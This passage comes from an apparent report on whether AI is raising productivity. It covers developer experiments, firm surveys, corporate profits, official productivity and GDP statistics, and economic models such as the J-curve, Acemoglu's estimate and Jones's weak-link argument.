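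METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had begun to use agents that carry out whole tasks. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), while the 47 new recruits took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 6% overall, and of 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially.

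These figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers did other work while an agent was running, so METR could not measure exactly how long each task took. METR regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown, and is redesigning the experiment.

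### A software company that set out to double its output

Software development is the best test of what happens after AI does a task, because AI is used most there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for the AI tools and set no limit on their use.

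The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

Only part of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the most productive people may simply have used AI more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their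 output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing.

The extra work then piled up at the review stage. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo more changes than before, which is reassuring, but a team that checks less may also notice fewer faults.

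AI raised output by 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the second estimate is statistically uncertain. Like the old steam factories, older code still works and is expensive to replace. Most large companies have much more old code than this one.

Spending on one of the main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and more than tenfold per pull request. That is still small compared with a developer's salary, so the spending was worthwhile if the added code was worth even a fraction as much as the old code. But the study by He and colleagues measured code, not sales, so even in this unusually well-documented case nobody knows how much of the gain reached customers or profits.

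### Who resists, and why

People inside companies resist AI for different reasons. An auditor, doctor or lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it no matter who or what wrote the draft, and professional rules may forbid putting a client's data into an outside tool. These professionals may have good reason to check every line. In the consultancy, 2.4 hours of checking a week would cancel out all the time saved.

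Employees who do save time have little reason to say so. If a department reports that it needs fewer hours, its head may not replace the next person who leaves. Challapally and colleagues found workers using personal AI accounts for their jobs at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed, often without the IT department's knowledge, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. These workers had adopted AI enthusiastically, but their employers could not plan around time savings they didn't know about.

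Wharton Human-AI Research's *GenAI in the Enterprise*, which summarises a 2025 survey of senior leaders, reports that middle managers have to redesign work and keep up morale, while executives are more optimistic and think mainly about strategy. Managers' rank and pay often depend on how many people they supervise, so using saved hours to cut a team can lower both. Marketing departments adopted AI quickly, but their use has levelled off, which leaders attribute to weariness with change and doubt about people's future roles.

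Boards are losing patience. At a dinner Peck attended, one human-resources executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their leadership team because those executives cannot make the change. Christian is paid to replace executives and Hornby's firm to transform companies, so both have an interest in describing the problem as large. Anthropic also names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth in the filing for its stock-market listing, though as a seller of AI it has reason to blame its customers' habits rather than its product.

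Some resistance to AI reflects reasonable doubts about the tools. When Challapally and colleagues asked executives and users at 52 organisations what kept AI from spreading, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and doubts about the quality of the output ranked second. Managers can help overcome reluctance by requiring employees to use AI, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not take up AI tools. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the gain came from practice, so a manager who demands results without giving employees time to learn may get them to use AI without much benefit.

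### What nearly 6,000 executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, is the broadest evidence so far on what AI has done for firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and a university asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. The survey found that 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. It counts robots and older kinds of machine learning as AI, and only 41% of firms used language models to write text.

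The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This measures only their own use, but American employees who answered the same question averaged 1.8 hours. If AI cut the time employees spent on the tasks they used it for by 30%, as it did in the consultancy, it saved them about 46 minutes a week, or 2% of their working time, not counting time spent checking its output.

About nine in ten firms reported that over the previous three years AI had not affected how many people they employed, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as the volume of sales per employee. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, roughly what one would expect if workers saved a percent or two of their time and firms put a small part of that time to use.

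The executives expected much more from the next three years:

| Average effect of AI at the firm | Executives: past three years | Executives: next three years | US employees: next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Employment | About zero | −0.7% | +0.5% |

American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% and reduce employment by 1.2%, whereas their staff expected it to add jobs. British executives who expected to employ fewer people thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less.

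The expected gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year, far from a discontinuity. But the survey could hardly have detected firms that expected one. Executives chose from five answers, the highest being any gain above 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. A firm that expected to double its output per employee counted the same as one that expected a 6% gain. About 12% of firms chose the highest answer. If those firms expected a 20% gain on average, the overall average would be about 2.9% instead of 1.4%. The average is also weighted by the number of answers in each country, so it mostly reflects British and German firms.

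Executives at these firms have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite well, but forecasting the effects of a new technology is harder, and they have no track record at it yet. They could also misjudge how AI has affected their firms so far, because they may not know about employees who use it privately. However, they should notice if their firm sells much more per employee, and most had not noticed such a rise.

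### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025 the press picked up a much starker figure from *The GenAI Divide*, whose summary states that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The figure comes from counting the organisations that had adopted a tool made for a specific task, whether they built it or bought it. Out of every 100 organisations, 60 had looked into such a tool, 20 had run a pilot and 5 had put one into use successfully. The other 95 include 40 that never looked into one and 40 that looked but never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that ran a pilot, 15 did not succeed, a failure rate of 75%.

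General-purpose chatbots did far better. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into use, a success rate of four in five. The study set these tools aside because they mainly helped individuals and did not change profits.

The percentages come from small samples. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They describe the percentages as directionally accurate and based on interviews. If the 52 organisations are the base, 5% is two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 16%.

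The research lasted only from January to June 2025. Large companies needed nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so one that began a pilot that January could not have reached full use before the research ended. A tool also counted as a success only if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which would exclude many modestly useful tools.

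Press coverage changed the claim further. Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth, a narrower test than the report's own, and gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The study supports the conclusion that few organisations in early 2025 had a specialised AI tool that visibly changed their results, but it cannot give a failure rate for AI projects in general.

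Wharton's survey from the same year suggests the opposite. More than 70% of leaders said their organisations measured the return on generative AI, and three in four of those reported a positive return. But any gain above the cost counts as positive, and the people answering had often approved the spending. McKinsey's 2026 survey used a stricter test. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026) reports, in a commentary by Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR, that only 6% of organisations owed more than 5% of their operating profit to AI, the same share as in 2025.

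### No payoff outside technology firms

On 24 October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made a similar claim about company accounts. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* states that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slok split the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into the seven biggest technology companies and the other 493. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising for the seven and flat for the rest, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). An earlier comparison in Fortune (2026) puts the seven companies' margins at about 15% in early 2023 and 25% in early 2026, while the others stayed at around 10%.

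The figures are probably right, but AI's effects are still small enough to be hard to see in them. If a firm's payroll is half of its sales and AI lets it do the same work with 0.29% less labour, the average gain in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, its margin rises from 10% to about 10.15%. Ordinary swings in energy prices or interest rates would hide that increase. Many of the trends also began before generative AI. Slok noted in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (August 2026) that health-care margins had halved since 2015.

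Margins would also be flat if the gains went to customers, as in the last row of the consultancy's table. The seven companies' results do not show that AI is profitable for the firms that use it, because several of the seven sell AI or the chips and computing power behind it. Part of their profit comes from the other companies' spending on AI.

Slok's note says that mainstream firms have begun to treat AI use as a cost that reduces their profit margins, and are cutting back because they do not need the latest models. Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, by contrast expects investment in AI to pay off in higher productivity and profits.

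### "Not yet" or "not much"

There are two possible explanations for the small results so far. One is that firms are still paying for data, training and redesign, and the gains will come later, as they did with electric motors. The other is that the tasks AI speeds up were never a large enough part of what limits most firms, so the gains will stay small. Slok has offered both. In July he blamed regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into workflows, problems that firms can overcome in time. By October he was arguing that businesses run on judgement and that AI does not understand trust, accountability or fairness, a limitation that more time would not necessarily fix.

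Evidence from the software company gives some support to each explanation. Its developers gained more as they used AI more, which fits "not yet". However, when He and colleagues averaged over all adopters, the gain levelled off after the first month, at 32% after three months and 41% after nine. Heavy users accounted for most of the growth. McKinsey's 6% figure also did not change over a year, which is some evidence against the idea that firms are steadily working through their difficulties, although one year is a short time.

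Better models might remove these difficulties, but there is little sign of that yet. He and colleagues could not detect an additional gain for AI users after any of three major model releases. However, they had few developers without AI to compare with, and their data end in April 2026, before today's strongest models were released. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. It also points out that randomised field experiments have compared having AI with not having it, so they do not show how much a better model adds.

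Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would best separate the two readings. Firms that succeed with AI are three times as likely to have redesigned their workflows, according to the commentary in Gordon, but firms may redesign their work where they already see a gain. An insurer with 200 claims offices could choose 100 at random, rebuild their work around AI agents, and give the other 100 only the AI tools. If the rebuilt offices settled far more claims per employee two years later, without making more mistakes, "not yet" would be right, at least for insurance. If both groups did about equally well, redesign would not be what was missing.

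Other evidence will come sooner, because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. By the end of 2027, it should show whether executives are moving towards the 1.4% they expected or still reporting 0.3%. Software companies should provide the earliest answer. If those whose programmers doubled their output by 2026 are neither selling more software per employee nor offering noticeably better products at the same price by 2028, firms that started later will have little reason to expect a delayed benefit.

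## Whether AI shows in the productivity statistics

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had spent two decades buying computers, yet output per hour was growing more slowly than before. Economists call this the Solow paradox. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) sees the same paradox today, with every company board discussing AI and almost no sign of it in the productivity figures.

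Growth in US output per hour eventually sped up, from about 1.5% a year between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s to close to 3% a year over the next decade. By 2005, output per hour was about 16% higher than it would have been without the speedup. Part of the gain came from makers of computers and chips, whose products were improving very fast, and part came from firms that used computers to reorganise, such as wholesalers and large retailers.

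The productivity boom that followed Solow's remark ended, although people usually quote the remark as a lesson in patience. Productivity growth was back at 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, even though smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning matured in those years. Baily and colleagues think this record should temper hopes that AI will repeat the boom of the late 1990s. Computers took a long time to raise productivity growth and the gain then faded, so anybody who expects AI to bring a discontinuity has to explain why its effect would last.

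### Investment that statisticians do not see

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a valuable new technology can lower measured productivity at first. A firm that installs one also has to train people, write new procedures and organize its data. The results last for years, as a machine does, but the firm records most of this work as ordinary running costs, and statisticians do not count it as output.

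Imagine an economy of 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. For three years, five of them stop making goods and reorganise the workplace instead. Their work then lets the economy produce three extra units every year.

| Period | Workers reorganising | Output that statisticians measure | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
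| Year 4 onwards | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year, although people work as hard and as usefully as before. In the fourth year it rises by more than 8%, from 95 to 103, although the real gain is 3%. A graph of it dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J.

The official figures also misattribute the gain. The economy used 15 units of work to produce its three extra units. Statisticians have no record of that work, so they count the whole gain as total factor productivity, as if the economy had become more efficient without that work.

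When the change is gradual, the error in measured growth of total factor productivity is roughly:

error = (hidden capital's share of income × its growth rate) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth rate)

Hidden investment is the reorganising that firms do this year, and hidden capital is what they have built up by reorganising so far. If hidden investment is 5% of output and growing by 20% a year, while hidden capital earns 2% of income and is growing by 15%, the official figures understate growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. If, some years later, hidden investment has stopped growing while hidden capital earns 6% of income and still grows by 5%, the figures overstate growth by 0.3 points.

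Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate the hidden investment in computers. If investors value a company at several dollars more for each extra dollar of software it owns, the excess presumably reflects the skills and procedures built around the software. With this investment included, they found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

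This result shows that the first half of the J can last for decades. Thirty years after Solow's remark, the official figures still understated the gains from computers overall, because firms had kept increasing their hidden investment. People could therefore keep attributing AI's weak showing to the J-curve for a very long time.

### Acemoglu's small number

A different approach is to estimate the effect of AI from the bottom up. The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. When one part of the economy becomes more efficient, the whole economy gains by the size of that improvement times that part's share of output. If electricity is 3% of output and becomes 10% cheaper to produce, the economy can produce about 0.3% more. Applied to AI, the formula is:

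gain in total factor productivity = share of output in the tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu fills it in with four numbers:

1. Tasks that AI could help with make up 19.9% of output. This figure relies on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of what language models could speed up.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these tasks within ten years, which brings the share down to 4.6%. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision.
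3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average of an experiment on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%).
4. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks this is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose results are easy to judge. He lowers the figure to 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, where success depends on context and has no clear measure.

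The next table changes one input at a time and then all three together, keeping labour's part of the cost the same.

| Inputs | Tasks AI can help with | Share of these that is profitable | Labour saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Cheaper to use | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% |
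| All three changes | 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.3% |

Roughly doubling any one of the three inputs to Acemoglu's formula still gives a productivity gain of less than 1.5% over ten years. Doubling all three multiplies the gain by eight, to 5.3%, but that is only about half a percentage point a year, and growth would return to its old rate after the decade. Acemoglu's estimate could therefore be far too low without the formula implying a discontinuity.

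The first input is clearly out of date. The ratings describe models of about GPT-4's ability, which answered questions and drafted text. In 2026, agents complete many programming tasks that would take a person several hours, so a new rating would surely put more than 19.9% of output within AI's reach.

The 23% figure is also probably out of date. A factory that wanted a computer to inspect its products usually had to pay for a custom system, which was worthwhile only on a large scale. A language model can do thousands of different tasks without being rebuilt, and its price has fallen steeply. By 2025, American workers were already using generative AI for 1% to 7% of their working hours, compared with the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected after ten years. An hour of AI use does not necessarily save money, but the share of tasks is more likely to exceed his figure than to fall short of it.

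Acemoglu's figure of a 27% saving has held up better than one might expect. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised developers' output by between 14% and 46%, depending on the method. Each pull request therefore took about 12% to 32% less of a developer's time, a range that includes Acemoglu's figure even though the tools were three years newer. Heavy users did much better, but they chose to use AI heavily, so the tools may not account for all of the difference.

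Acemoglu's formula also assumes that the economy makes full use of whatever it saves. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted in March 2026, criticises some estimates of AI's effect for similarly assuming that workers use all the time they save productively. In the firms discussed in the previous section, workers spent some of that time on longer breaks and more careful reports.

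Acemoglu's most important omission is research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on scientific discovery in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change, in which more fields use deep learning for research, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's defence is that he looks only ten years ahead and does not expect such discoveries to matter much in that time.

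That defence looks weakest for software, because AI already does part of the research there and a better program can reach its users within days. It is stronger for medicine and heavy industry, where a discovery made in 2026 may still need trials or a factory in 2034. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will probably add nothing measurable to output per hour by then. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu's doubts with Brynjolfsson's expectation of "massive productivity gains". Both could be right, because Brynjolfsson is talking about a potential that AI is creating and Acemoglu about the next ten years.

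### What the official figures show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised release of 8 December. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. Both figures are close to the long-run average.

Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter alone, the fastest since 2020, with output rising strongly and hours unchanged. The actual increase in those three months was about 1.2%, and the annualised rate is the growth that would result if that pace continued for a year. The first estimate had been 3.6%, and economists polled by Reuters for *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) had expected a revision to only 4.5%.

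Quarterly productivity figures swing widely because statisticians calculate productivity by dividing one large estimate by another, so a small error in either carries into the result. Suppose quarterly growth typically lands about 3 points above or below its trend. It would then take about 36 years of data to be confident that the trend had risen from 1.5% to 2%, and about four years to confirm a rise to 3%. A rise to 10% would stand out within a quarter or two. The calculation is crude, but it shows that the official statistics could miss a modest effect of AI for years but would quickly reveal an economic explosion, and they have not shown one.

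The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* deals with this noise by assuming that trend productivity growth stays roughly constant for long periods and then shifts. Its statistical model estimates the probability that the economy is now in a period of fast growth rather than a slow one. Even a high probability would not show that AI was the cause.

The Federal Reserve has published the most direct official assessment of why productivity growth has picked up in recent years. In it, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth in the whole economy appears to be small so far. They think the pickup mostly reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports a similar view from Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon,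 who credits a decade of older automation, capital spending, and tighter control of costs after firms hired too many people following the pandemic.

The timing suggests that AI explains little of the recent recovery in productivity. In September 2023 only 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. If these firms were of average size and each had become 10% more productive, productivity across the economy would have risen by less than 0.4%. Output per hour also fell during 2022, so a comparison that begins with ChatGPT's release starts from a low point and makes the recovery look like an effect of AI.

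However, although Carollo and colleagues published their Federal Reserve paper on 12 November, they finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter and the autumn's rapid growth in the use of agents. They also think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still ahead.

If AI were already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but that adoption explained little of the overall pickup since late 2022. A small set of industries accounted for most of the gains, while industries that together produce nearly two thirds of the economy's output contributed nothing on balance.

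Even the link between adoption and growth may not be an effect of AI. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, examines whether the industries and states that use AI most in 2025 and 2026 were already doing better between 2016 and 2024. If they were, the link may exist because successful industries are quicker to buy new tools.

The strongest figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's growth had averaged 7.68% since 2010. It employs only 1.8% of workers but accounts for roughly 7% of output, because each worker produces about four times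 as much as the average worker. Growth six points above the sector's average therefore adds about 0.4 points to the figure for the whole economy.

The St. Louis Fed says only that this might be an early sign of gains from AI. The sector both sells and uses AI, and new data centres need few staff, so opening more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if no programmer or editor works any faster.

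### Building data centres and using them

AI can boost the economy in two ways, only one of which depends on the technology being useful. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces in a period, including new buildings and equipment. Building a data centre therefore adds to GDP, whether or not anybody ever needs the computing power.

An imported chip adds nothing to GDP at that stage. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, of which $6 billion pays for servers made abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract $6 billion of imports, and GDP rises by the remaining $4 billion. Roytburg reports that net American imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the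 Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate that AI-related spending has contributed meaningfully to growth since the start of 2025, with software and computers the largest contributors. But in quarters when imports jumped, subtracting them cancelled much of the gain.

GDP grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment, consumer spending and government spending as the sources of growth, and investment as the main reason it rose from 2.2% in the second quarter. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew faster, at 5.8%, but part of that spending went on imports. One strong quarter is not enough to establish a trend, because growth varies widely between quarters. *U.S. economy grew at rapid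 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that it fell from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% in the fourth.

Building for AI can also displace other building. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker housing investment is offsetting the surge in data centre investment for now. Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson describes the AI boom as a shock first to demand and later to supply (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Companies are now competing for chips, power and builders, which raises prices. Jefferson places productivity gains, which could lower prices, only "in the future", and gives no date.

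The second kind of boost can begin once the data centre opens. Suppose a bank pays it $3 million a year for AI services. The data centre's contribution to GDP rises by $3 million, but the bank's falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract what a firm buys from other firms and uses up. The country's GDP rises only if the bank serves more customers, serves them better, or frees staff who then produce something elsewhere. If it does none of these, the figures show a more productive technology sector, a less productive bank and no gain overall. Such a pattern would fit both the St. Louis Fed's numbers and the flat results Apollo found outside technology companies.

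AI could raise output per hour in ways that have little to do with better methods of work. One is capital deepening, which RAND defines as workers having more or better equipment, such as extra ovens in a bakery. Another is a change in who is working. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does their tasks, the remaining workers are more experienced on average, which raises output per hour.

Some gains may also be missing from the statistics. Soto and colleagues point out that for many services statisticians infer output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves its fee, its revenue from the same contracts falls by half. Unless the price index records the lower fee, the firm appears to have produced half as much. Messer mentions the millions of people who now get medical or legal help from a chatbot and could not get it before. GDP includes little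 of what a free answer is worth to them, and if a free answer replaces a paid consultation, GDP falls.

### Whether the J-curve could ever fail

The J-curve can fit almost any result unless someone specifies in advance how deep the productivity dip should be and how long it should last. Weak productivity could be taken as a sign that firms were still investing, and strong productivity as a sign that the investment had paid off. But a disappointing technology would also produce weak figures in its early years.

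The J-curve theory limits how much growth can be hidden. To hide one percentage point of growth for one year, hidden investment has to rise by about 1% of output. If everybody worked a 40-hour week, that would be 24 minutes a week spent on training and reorganising. Hiding another point the next year takes another 24 minutes a week. If AI were adding five points a year to growth and none of it appeared for three years, people would be spending about six hours of every working week on reorganisation, and managers would notice. The J-curve could therefore be hiding a gain of a point or so from AI, but not the start of explosive growth.

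The argument also requires firms to be reorganising, but in the Census Bureau's survey, 64% of the firms that used AI had changed nothing about their business to do so. Such firms are making little hidden investment that could raise productivity later. The defenders' best reply is that a few large firms may be doing most of the reorganising, just as a few do most of the spending.

Data on individual firms provide a better test than data on the whole economy. Messer cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper on American factories as confirmation of the J-curve. Factories that adopted industrial AI, mostly of kinds older than generative AI, became less productive at first, while those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. The finding of faster growth covers only factories that survived, and the ones that AI harmed most may have closed. Still, the study shows that the initial dip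 is real and detectable, and researchers could repeat the study for generative AI.

In February 2026 Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, urged economists to look for early indicators of AI's effects in the data and in businesses. Her speech, published as Daly (2026), *The AI Moment?*, stresses that such transformations take time. If the J-curve is the right explanation for AI's small effect so far, several things should happen:

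- Firms that redesign their work should do worse than similar firms for a year or two and then clearly better. Firms that only buy the tools should show neither the dip nor the rise.
- Spending on training, data and reorganisation should grow quickly now and level off before measured productivity speeds up.
- Productivity growth in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and professional services, should pull away from growth in industries such as construction and hospitality.

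Soto and colleagues also regard the third of these as a possible sign of wider economic change, along with a clear link between companies' capital spending and their productivity. In their data, heavily exposed industries have faster growth, but they also did before generative AI, and the gap had not clearly widened by mid-2026.

Messer expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. Counted from the release of ChatGPT, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. He sells AI to companies, which gives him a reason to expect gains soon, but a forecast with a deadline is more useful than a promise of eventual gains. If the gap between heavy and light users of AI is no wider by the end of 2030 than it was in 2026, and firms have meanwhile stopped increasing what they spend on reorganisation, hidden investment will no longer explain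 the missing gains.

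## Why great ability at some tasks may barely raise output

An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive. At 2% growth a year, average income less than triples in fifty years. Jones uses this comparison to explain how a technology can improve enormously without raising incomes nearly as much. Computers invert matrices (a standard calculation on grids of numbers) very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

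His other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after record cold at launch made its rubber O-ring seals brittle and they leaked. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, as Conversable Economist recounts, and Jones's weak-link argument applies the same idea to AI. Jones also cites the supply chains that broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic.

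The argument holds even if AI is very capable. Acemoglu bases his low estimate on the assumption that AI will do few tasks cheaply within ten years, whereas Jones accepts that AI and robots may one day do every task. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, described giving an AI model a problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. The model solved it correctly in five minutes.

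Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI on the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

### The formula

Suppose that producing anything takes two groups of tasks. X is the amount of work done on tasks that AI can take over, Z is the amount done on all other tasks, and Y is output. Economists often combine them like this:

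1/Y^m = a/X^m + b/Z^m, where m = (1 − σ)/σ

Here a and b are fixed weights, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between machines and labour. When σ is below 1, m is positive, and each group of tasks adds a drag on output that grows as the group gets scarcer. More X can reduce the drag from the first group almost to zero, but it does not change the drag from the second.

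In a competitive market, the share of income that a group of tasks earns equals its share of the total drag. Call the share that X earns s. If AI makes X unlimited, the first term vanishes and the total drag falls to (1 − s) times its old size. Output therefore rises by this factor:

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this factor is 1/(1 − s). Software earns about 2% of American income, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Unlimited work on tasks that earn 30% of income would raise output by 43%. The next table gives the factor for other values.

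| Share of income | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.8, the same 30% of tasks that added 43% above would make the economy more than four times as large. At 1 or above, unlimited work on any one task gives unlimited output. In the published article, Jones estimates that automating all cognitive labour would raise output by 19% if it made up half of all inputs, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

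Most of the gain in output comes from the first improvements in AI's productivity. With σ at 0.5 and a share of 30%, making AI twice as productive on those tasks raises output by 18%, ten times as productive by 37%, and a hundred times by 42%. Once AI is good at a task, making it superhuman at the same task adds little. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is worth more to the economy than its predecessor mainly if it can also do other kinds of work that its predecessor could not.

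Output falls far more when a task is lost than it rises when the task is perfected. Unlimited software would raise output by 2%, but if nine tenths of software stopped working, output would fall by 15% at the same σ. Jones concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner, because a criminal could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system.

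The formula holds Z fixed, so it leaves out one large effect. It counts the value of unlimited legal drafting but not the value of other work the former drafters might do. If the workers behind that 30% of income could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, Z would also rise by 43%, and output would double. If the automated tasks used half of all inputs and σ were 0.2, the same move would raise the gain from 19% to 138%. The actual gain lies between the figures with and without this effect, because a tax accountant, for example, cannot quickly become a nurse, but the small numbers usually quoted for this argument are the low end of the range.

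### What automation did in the past

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examined the American economy since 1950 to see whether weak links had held back growth before. They have released several drafts. Unless another is named, this report uses version 0.4 of 29 March 2026, which they call preliminary.

In their framework, a firm has a person do each task until a machine becomes cheaper. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing.

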